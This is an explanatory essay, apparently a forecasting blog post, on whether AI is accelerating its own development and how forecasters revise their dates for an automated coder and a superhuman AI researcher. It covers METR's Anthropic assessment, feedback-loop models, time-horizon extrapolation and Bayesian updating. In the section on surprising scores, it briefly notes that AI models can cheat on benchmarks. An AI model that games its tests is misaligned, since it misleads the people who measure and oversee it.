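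Under the square-root assumption, the speed-up of 1.6 that METR attributes to AI would require researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive as they were in the comparison period. Kwa's lower limit of 2 would give a speed-up of 1.4, and a productivity increase by a factor of 1.6 would give only 1.3. The surveys and code counts are consistent with a large role for AI, but they don't establish METR's figure of 80%.

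### One-time gain or feedback loop

Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, it won't necessarily cause another. A company that gives every researcher a good coding assistant may double its pace once and then continue at the new rate. In a feedback loop, faster research produces better assistants, which speed up research again. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this process in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

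A simple version of the question compares two quantities. Each doubling of capability makes research faster by a factor s. But the easy ideas run out, so the next doubling needs d times as much research. If staff and computing power stay the same, then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × d / s

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that each further one needs 25% more research.

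| Gain in research speed per doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 5.0 months | 6.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Both of the lower rows include feedback, but growth accelerates only in the last one, where it is hyperbolic and would become infinite after about 37 months. Some limit must therefore slow it before then. In the middle row, feedback exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the curve looks like an ordinary exponential. A company with no feedback could produce the same curve by adding enough staff and computing power. A shift to a steeper, constant slope is therefore consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove that one exists.

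As with the ECI, we can't tell from the scores so far whether Anthropic's slope is still rising. A slope that rose steadily from 20 to 32 points a year between October 2025 and October 2026 would produce almost the same scores as a constant slope of 26. If the slope kept rising at that rate, the index would gain about 38 points in the following year instead of 26. The forecaster may need most of that year to distinguish the two cases.

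Evidence about how the research works could give an earlier answer. METR learned that AI mainly assists people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". A feedback loop is still possible if AI only assists people, as long as the assistants improve with every generation, and faster than the problems get harder. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it.

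METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without such a bottleneck, the new pace could continue. For the pace to increase, s must also be larger than d, unless staff or computing power grow faster than before.

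A more direct test would use the dates when Anthropic's staff received each new model. If a feedback loop caused the gains, progress should speed up some months after researchers get a much better assistant, even if the next training run is no larger than the trend predicts. If large training runs caused the gains, progress should follow the size of the runs. Better still, Anthropic could run an experiment that delays access to a new model for randomly chosen research teams and compares how many useful improvements they and the other teams find. The result would be far more informative than a poll, although ideas spreading between teams would make the difference look smaller than it is.

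McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish within weeks an analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy. Yearly figures for research staff and for computing power used in experiments would let outsiders estimate how much of the speed-up might be due to AI rather than to growth in staff or computing power, even if Anthropic kept its techniques secret.

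## From a steeper trend to a date for automation

A steeper trend brings forward the date when AI could take over a job. To calculate that date, a forecaster needs AI's current capability, its rate of improvement, and the capability at which the job counts as automated. The last is usually the least certain, but an error in any of them can move the date by months or years.

### Counting the doublings

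If the time horizon is now h, the target is H and the doubling time is D, then exponential growth gives

time to target = D × log₂(H / h)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A work-month is 167 hours, or 14 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.8 doublings. At METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, the horizon would reach a work-month in February 2028, June 2027 or January 2027. These dates are an illustration, not a forecast, because they start from a single imprecise measurement and nobody has shown that a model with a one-month horizon could replace anyone.

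The other inputs matter as much as the doubling time. At a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the 7 hours and 11 minutes that Opus 4.6 managed on METR's private tasks delays the date by three months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about ten months, and raising the target from a work-month to a work-year adds fifteen. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a doubling time of 125 days and projected that the 80% horizon would reach one month in February 2029. That is 20 months later than the June 2027 date above, although the two doubling times are almost the same.

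### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …)

If S is the sum in the bracket, multiplying it by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.9 × S = S − 1, and S is 10. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, D. The first n doublings take 10 × D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The table applies this to Opus 4.6.

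| First doubling | Work-month, constant pace | Work-month, shrinking doublings | Work-year, constant pace | Work-year, shrinking doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028 | November 2027 | January 2030 | December 2028 | June 2031 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2027 | September 2028 | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2026 | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2028 |

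In the middle row, the shrinking doublings bring the date for a work-month forward by only two months but the date for a work-year by eight. The further away the target is, the more its date depends on the assumed shrinkage. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after time D/s. With D at 131 days, that happens in April 2033 if s is 5%, in September 2029 if it is 10% and in November 2027 if it is 20%. As the reanalysis of METR's data showed, the measurements contain almost no information about s.

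Forecasters have a reason to use such a curve even if AI does not speed up its own development. A model that can plan, check and correct its work for a month may need few new skills to do so for two. A model that succeeded at more than half of tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

Full automation may not require an infinite horizon. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that a software engineer spends a quarter of a roughly 40-year career actually working, which adds up to ten years of uninterrupted work. An AI with an 80% horizon of ten years, or about 88,000 hours, could do more than any one person does in a career. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, an ordinary exponential trend that starts from Opus 4.6 and doubles every 131 days would reach a ten-year 80% horizon in mid-2031.

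The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. It replied to critics of superexponential growth that its forecast had put some probability on both exponential and superexponential curves, and that new models were already above the exponential trend. The position of the new models is weak evidence for superexponential growth, because a one-time change to a faster exponential would also put them above the old line. A forecaster who fits the recent, steeper trend and then adds both shrinking doubling times and a speed-up from AI may count the same acceleration more than once.

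### The parts of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has since built a model that represents the feedback explicitly. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Larger training runs and better training methods both increase effective compute. For example, a method that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles the effective compute of a training run of a given size.

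The model first needs the amount of effective compute at which an automated coder appears. The forecasters originally chose the horizon such a coder would need, the current doubling time, and how much the trend steepens as effective compute grows. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised their doubling times to 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

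Under a simple exponential, that cut brings the date about six months closer. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in spring 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one work-year around April 2029 and three work-years around October 2029. For a date before April 2029, growth would have to accelerate or the four-hour estimate would have to be too low.

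Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It's unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend bends upwards. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

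time to automated coder = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and D is the doubling time of the excess, U − 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5 months. With these values, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes one input at a time.

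| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Target uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The target matters less here than the present uplift and its growth, both of which are hard to measure. Staff surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The excess over 1 doubled about every two months, or about every 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above trend. If staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But if working with impressive new tools makes people more optimistic, the surveys will show growth that isn't real. A METR experiment gave an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to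 take part.

The forecasters used AI companies' revenue as a third way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs.

Even with an automated coder, someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill known in the model as research taste. Faster coding lets a company set up more experiments, but progress is still limited by the computing power available to run them. Better taste lets researchers learn more from each experiment with the same computing power. As AI improves at both coding and research taste, the company improves its software faster, which raises effective compute and makes the next AI better still. This feedback weakens as new ideas become harder to find. Since August,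 the model has also included the need to train a new AI before a company benefits from most software improvements, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

The date depends heavily on how strong the feedback is before coding is fully automated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would provide smaller speed-ups in the years before full automation. The other assumption that can move the date by years is the upward bend of the horizon, which matters less when the forecasters use uplift.

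The forecasters' own ranges differed widely in August, even with the same model. Kokotajlo put 80% of his probability for an automated coder between January 2027 and April 2030. Eli Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070.

### The update of 10 November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's judgement that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and its guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

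The calculation that gave 1.6 for a pace 1.9 times as fast gives 1.67 for a doubling. If the 80% applies to the logarithm of the pace instead, a doubling gives 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, and METR's upper figure of 3 gives 2.4.

The speed-up of 1.7 applies to AI progress as a whole, so under the earlier square-root assumption researchers would have to be 2.9 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues calculate that reaching this speed-up in November 2026 would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

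They focus on when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive. They define this as roughly the point when a company would prefer a research team made up only of AIs to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
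| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

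The July and September dates in the first row differ because the later one allows for uncertainty about the parameters. In the fourth row, the December date is based on staff estimates of past productivity, taken at face value, while the July date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful speed-up a year ago, so the whole gain happened within twelve months. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" is possible, in which better software can keep accelerating progress without more hardware. The model doesn't establish that this is possible.

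All the forecasters now expect SAR in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The February date needs particular caution. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up they had inferred from METR's report. Even their most aggressive assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the date comes from a small and unusual group of futures. This method is right if the model is sound and the speed-up really is 1.7. If METR's estimate is too high, or if the model leaves out whatever caused the speed-up, the selected futures match the present for the wrong reasons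 and may be a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date, because AI's contribution then grew more slowly than in most of the futures selected without that requirement.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes fast acceleration very seriously, agrees that the debate needs much more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

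### Holding today's pace or compounding it

The straight-line extension of research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. In the AI Futures Model, better AI raises that pace further. The model's date for SAR is five to seven months earlier, partly because of this compounding and partly because AI starts with better research taste in most of the selected futures. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026.

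A simplified calculation isolates the effect of compounding. Suppose SAR requires 17 more months of progress at the pace Anthropic would have without the AI-attributable speed-up. At a constant speed-up of 1.7, this takes ten months. Between May and November, the speed-up would have grown from 1.2 to 1.7. If it keeps growing by the same factor every six months, reaching SAR takes about eight months. If SAR requires three times as much progress, reaching it takes 30 months with a constant speed-up and about 17 with a growing one.

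| Progress still needed, at the pace without the speed-up | Speed-up stays at 1.7 | Speed-up keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 51 months | 30 months | 17 months |

Compounding therefore matters little unless SAR is far away, in which case it matters a great deal. A forecaster who thinks current AI is still poor at choosing research directions will get a date in 2027 only by assuming strong compounding. Someone who thinks it already matches an ordinary researcher can get the same date by assuming that progress continues at today's pace.

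Whether to expect compounding depends on what caused the recent acceleration. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. If AI accounted for 40% of the doubling instead of 80%, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.25. The compounding forecast would then lose much of its basis. The constant-pace forecast would barely change as long as the other inputs kept growing, because Anthropic would still be moving twice as fast as before.

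The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives SAR in 2027 a probability under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically, which is a reason to forecast a range of years rather than a specific month.

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecasters call for an industry-wide pause, so they are estimating what would happen if companies ignored their advice. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of such a slowdown.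 If a forecaster puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at 65% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027 at 30%, the overall probability is about 46%.

### Success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam, a technology writer, objects that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. In September, OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often its AI succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini Argon. In November, OpenAI extended its series and changed its method.

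Naam estimates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he corrected for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used. The models' ECI scores would suggest 80% horizons of roughly six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times too long.

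Some of this gap was predictable, because METR estimated that someone who knows a project well might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A task that takes the testers 160 minutes could therefore count as a 16-minute task inside OpenAI. A tenfold difference in human speed would leave only a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI and a 4.1-fold gap at Google. That would be close to the estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the horizon is two or three times shorter on random internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite. But ten is the top of METR's range, and the difference will often be smaller.

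Unclear requests and broken tools can also greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose an AI's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and then 15% of all tasks become impossible regardless of length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the AI must now succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a third. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Naam's correction addresses this problem, but his result depends on how well he estimates the share of faulty tasks. He maintains that other plausible estimates do not change his conclusions much.

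If the gap stayed constant at 33-fold, it would delay the forecasts by five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-task horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicts. Redwood Research did not see its smaller gap growing rapidly. June to October is a short period for measuring a trend, and the mix of tasks can change as researchers learn what AI is good at. If researchers respond to better AI by giving it harder tasks of the same length, the measured success rate may stay flat while AI becomes more useful.

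### From a benchmark to a job

Even a perfectly measured horizon might be of little use for predicting automation. In 2025, Second Thoughts objected to people who read METR's first study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study provides little evidence about that date, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

The horizon also depends strongly on the kind of task. Redwood Research estimates that it is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Combined with the two- or threefold shortfall on internal tasks, this implies a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the internal ones. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about two years of progress, so a forecaster's choice of tasks can greatly change the date predicted from the same model.

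The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism, which is why it moved from horizons to coding uplift. Uplift measures progress towards automation more directly, because a company automates coding when AI makes its engineers' own coding unnecessary. But a critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted for that date, and that benchmark scores and data centres had made the scenario look more accurate than it was. The forecasters' side replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since risen above the scenario's prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but customers may pay a great deal for AI that still needs constant supervision.

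The forecasters have a stronger answer in METR's Anthropic assessment, which concerns the pace of AI progress itself. AI could be speeding up research substantially even if it often fails at tasks longer than 16 minutes, because a researcher can discard failed attempts, correct a nearly finished one or run many at once. An 80% horizon doesn't measure the value of any of these. This answer is weaker for SAR than for the present speed-up, because SAR must do the research without people to catch its mistakes.

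If OpenAI's real-task horizon was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported for METR's newest tasks, it would reach only about four hours by the end of 2027. An AI that fails at a fifth of its four-hour assignments would struggle to run a research programme alone. The 2027 forecasts can therefore be right only if the real-task horizon grows much faster than the benchmark trend, or if most of the measured failures come from faults that companies can fix quickly. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the same series every month with a fixed set of task types, and by separating the AI's mistakes from unclear requests and broken tools.

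## Revising a forecast after a surprise

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their forecast dates by years, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Whether they moved them too far depends on how likely they had thought such a result was and how reliable they think the measurement is. They can use probability theory to calculate from these two judgements how much to revise their forecasts.

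### Two slopes and two surprising scores

In an invented example, an index has been rising by 8 points a year. Using a base rate from earlier technologies, a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the slope has just doubled to 16. Scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 points. Six months later, a new model scores 9 points above the starting level. The expected gain was 4 points at the old slope and 8 at the new one.

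Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the new slope by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score is under each slope. If the noise is normal, and the score misses the old line by d and the new line by d′, then

likelihood ratio = e^((d² − d′²) / (2σ²))

Here the misses are 5 points and 1 point, so the ratio is e³, or about 20. The odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. Three months later another model scores 11 points above the start, where the lines predicted 6 and 12. The misses are again 5 and 1, so the odds rise another twentyfold and the probability reaches 98%.

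Normally distributed noise produces a miss of 5 points or more only about 1% of the time. Misses this large are more common in real AI scores, because scoring programs can have faults and models can cheat. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives them a chance of about 9%. Under that distribution, each score multiplies the odds by only 8.

| | Chance of new slope, normal noise | Expected slope | Chance of new slope, fat-tailed noise | Expected slope |
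|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 8.8 | 10% | 8.8 |
| After one score | 69% | 13.5 | 47% | 11.8 |
| After two scores | 98% | 15.8 | 88% | 15.0 |

Fat tails matter most for the most extreme results. If the first model had scored 20 points above the start, that score would have multiplied the odds by over a million under normal noise, but by only 3 under fat-tailed noise. Both slopes' predictions would have been so far off that a faulty measurement would be the most likely explanation. A forecaster who assumes fat-tailed noise would therefore barely revise the forecast in response to the highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is over 270 hours.

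The revision should be smaller if the same tests produced both scores, because their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the two scores together multiply the odds by 39 instead of about 400, and the probability of the new slope, assuming normal noise, ends at 81%. The forecaster may also have left out an explanation, such as a level jump of unknown size, anywhere from 0 to 10 points. If they give that jump another 10%, the old trend has a probability of only about 1% after both scores, but the choice between the new slope, at 68%, and the jump, at 31%, remains unsettled.

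### Why a rational forecast has no predictable drift

A forecaster who is 30% confident today, and is sure that next month's data will raise this to 50%, already has a reason to be at 50%. So the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is, must equal today's probability. If good news has a 40% chance and would raise the forecast from 30% to 60%, bad news must lower it to 10%, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

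This rule allows very large revisions as long as they are rare. If a result with a 4% chance would bring the average expected date forward by 36 months, all the other results must push it back by 1.5 months on average. A forecaster can therefore check a planned revision by asking how far the opposite result would have moved the forecast. If a disappointing report would not have changed it, an exciting one should change it less than planned.

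The rule holds for the probability of a fixed event and for an average, but not for a median date. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in each year. The median arrival is then always about 6.6 years away, so each year without the technology pushes the median back by a year, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The probability of arrival by a fixed deadline ten years away does follow the rule. It starts at 65% and falls to 61% after a year without the technology, but the 10% chance of arrival in that first year, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances the fall.

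### Belief movement and uncertainty

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, two economists, turned the no-drift rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure how much a forecaster's probability p moves by adding up its squared changes:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

Uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability a forecaster assigns to an event. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement, meaning the expected squared change in p, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Because next month's p equals today's on average, the expected squared change is the average of next month's p² minus today's p². Uncertainty is p − p², and since p stays the same on average, uncertainty is expected to fall by the same amount.

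If a forecaster's probability swings between 30% and 70% every month for a year, its total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 1.92. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% should expect a total of at most 0.21 before the question is settled, and would reach 1.92 no more than about one time in nine. Too little movement suggests the opposite fault. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points has moved by 0.025, while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. They probably had good evidence early and were slow to use it.

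The equality holds on average over many questions, so it can rarely show that someone updated irrationally on a single question. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 20%, 40% and then 70% looks erratic and ends up no less uncertain, but their movement is only 0.14, which is below their initial uncertainty of 0.21. Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the date of an automated coder more certain, AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But evidence for a later date might leave the forecasters less confident, because it spreads the probability over more years.

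Repeated revisions in one direction are weak evidence of bias. If up and down are equally likely, four revisions will all go the same way one time in eight. Such runs also look worse in hindsight, because anyone who started at 10% on something that turned out to be true had to move upwards, usually in several steps. A run across many questions would be stronger evidence, but outcomes in AI share a cause. If progress speeds up, forecasts of coding scores, revenue and automation dates will all be too slow, so fifty misses may amount to only a few independent ones.

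Reported beliefs also contain noise. A forecaster who commented on AI Futures Project's April update placed his views between those of two colleagues, then checked his own numbers and corrected himself. He admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Such changes add to the total movement in a forecast without any new evidence.

### Earlier misses on benchmarks

Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks well before the accelerations of 2024 and 2025. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of four benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Scores on a video test improved slightly faster than they expected, while resistance to manipulated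 images improved more slowly.

The questions and tests stayed fixed, so these misses came entirely from new data. Almost all of the surprise on MATH came from one Google model, Minerva, which appeared at the end of June. A forecaster who had checked progress a month earlier would have had little reason to revise the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting panels, saw a similar surprise in 2026. By May, AI had nearly reached the levels that its panel's median forecasts gave for the end of the year. Here too, the data was new but the question had not changed, and the result is good evidence that the panel underestimated short-term progress. It is weaker evidence about the panel's dates for general AI, which also depend on abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

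On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, median dates for general AI moved later over a period when measured progress sped up. Part of this may be the ordinary drift of a median as time passes without the event. The definition also matters, because Metaculus's question on the first general AI system requires the system to assemble a model car as well as pass tests of knowledge and programming. Faster progress in coding may not help much with the assembly. The medians alone can't show how much of the move came from drift, robotics or forecasters' slow reaction to the coding data. A monthly record of the probability that general AI arrives by a fixed year would help to separate these causes.

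Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

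Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress. In a survey about 2025, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure. So a forecaster can't correct for past misses by simply predicting faster progress on everything.

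### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the faster recent pace was real.

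Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra withdrew her January forecast and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The January forecast gave a horizon that long about a 1% chance, if its distribution was roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

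Her January median implied that the horizon would double every 5.8 months. At that pace, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 44 hours by December. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double every three and a half months. So about two fifths of her revision, measured in doublings, came from the higher starting point and the rest from a steeper slope. But the 12-hour starting point was uncertain. If the horizon started instead at the 7 hours and 11 minutes that Opus 4.6 achieved on METR's private tasks, the old pace would bring it to 26 hours, barely above her original median.

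Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and she had other evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which are precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

She also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can be split into parts, and most year-long projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If AIs can split up projects like this, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Her colleague Tom proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it. The horizon could then grow superexponentially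 when measured in the time one person would need, while growing steadily when measured in the time a team would need.

The outcome is hard to score. In November, The Information reported a horizon of about a work week, which is much closer to 44 hours than to 100 and suggests that Cotra may have overcorrected. But METR based that figure on longer, partly different tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A forecast would have been easier to score if it had named a task suite and included a rule for what to do if the suite ran out of hard tasks.

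One of Cotra's forecasts ended the month unchanged. In January, she had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 was released, it felt about right to her again. She thought AI was still worse than people at the judgement and creativity that research also requires.

### The AI Futures medians

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have revised their dates in both directions. The table gives the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

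| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | General AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The rows use different milestones, so only those with the same milestone can be compared. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, charts a single series for the "superhuman coder". It describes the authors' forecasts as drifting towards its own, later dates during 2025 and then abruptly returning to earlier ones. The forecasts did move this way, but the milestone also changed, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder. A superhuman coder does everything a company's best engineer can, much faster and more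 cheaply. An automated coder is one that a company would rather keep than its human engineers.

A changed model caused much of the move in 2025. Lifland's median for general AI went from 2031 to 2033 in July, after AI Futures Project corrected errors in its timelines model. In December, the group's new model gave later dates than the old one, with smaller speed-ups before full automation. Newspapers reported the later dates as an expert pushing back the forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The group wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this coverage contained substantial errors.

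In April 2026, AI Futures Project changed the data, the model's inputs and the threshold at once. It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's revised suite. Kokotajlo cut his estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. On a plain exponential that starts from an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, his two changes together bring the forecast forward by 23 months. The lower threshold accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change comes first.

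Opus 4.6 influenced all three changes. Its score went into the data, it supported the shorter doubling time, and its "impressiveness" was Kokotajlo's reason for the lower threshold. Using it in all three may be justified, since a score and the experience of using a model are partly separate evidence. But if Kokotajlo was impressed by the same skills that METR measured, he counted some of the surprise twice.

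In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast dates only slightly and felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report. In Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in November mainly because of new data. The surprise concerned the speed-up before full automation, which the December model had lowered. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion, so they revised their dates before they knew which part of the model to repair.

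A surprise this large could mean that a rare event happened, that the model was wrong, or that the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A forecaster who gave the speed-up a 4% chance before the report should then raise that to 25%, or to 63% if METR would report a false speed-up only 2% of the time. To be nearly certain, they would need either great confidence in METR or a starting probability well above 4%. A higher starting probability is reasonable because the 4% came from a model, which may be wrong. If they give the model a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and a large speed-up a 30% chance in that case, they start at 9%. With a 10% rate of false reports, they end at 45%.

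### Overreaction or late updating

Zvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of November's revisions made up for earlier failures to revise, and asks whether people really needed confirmation from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

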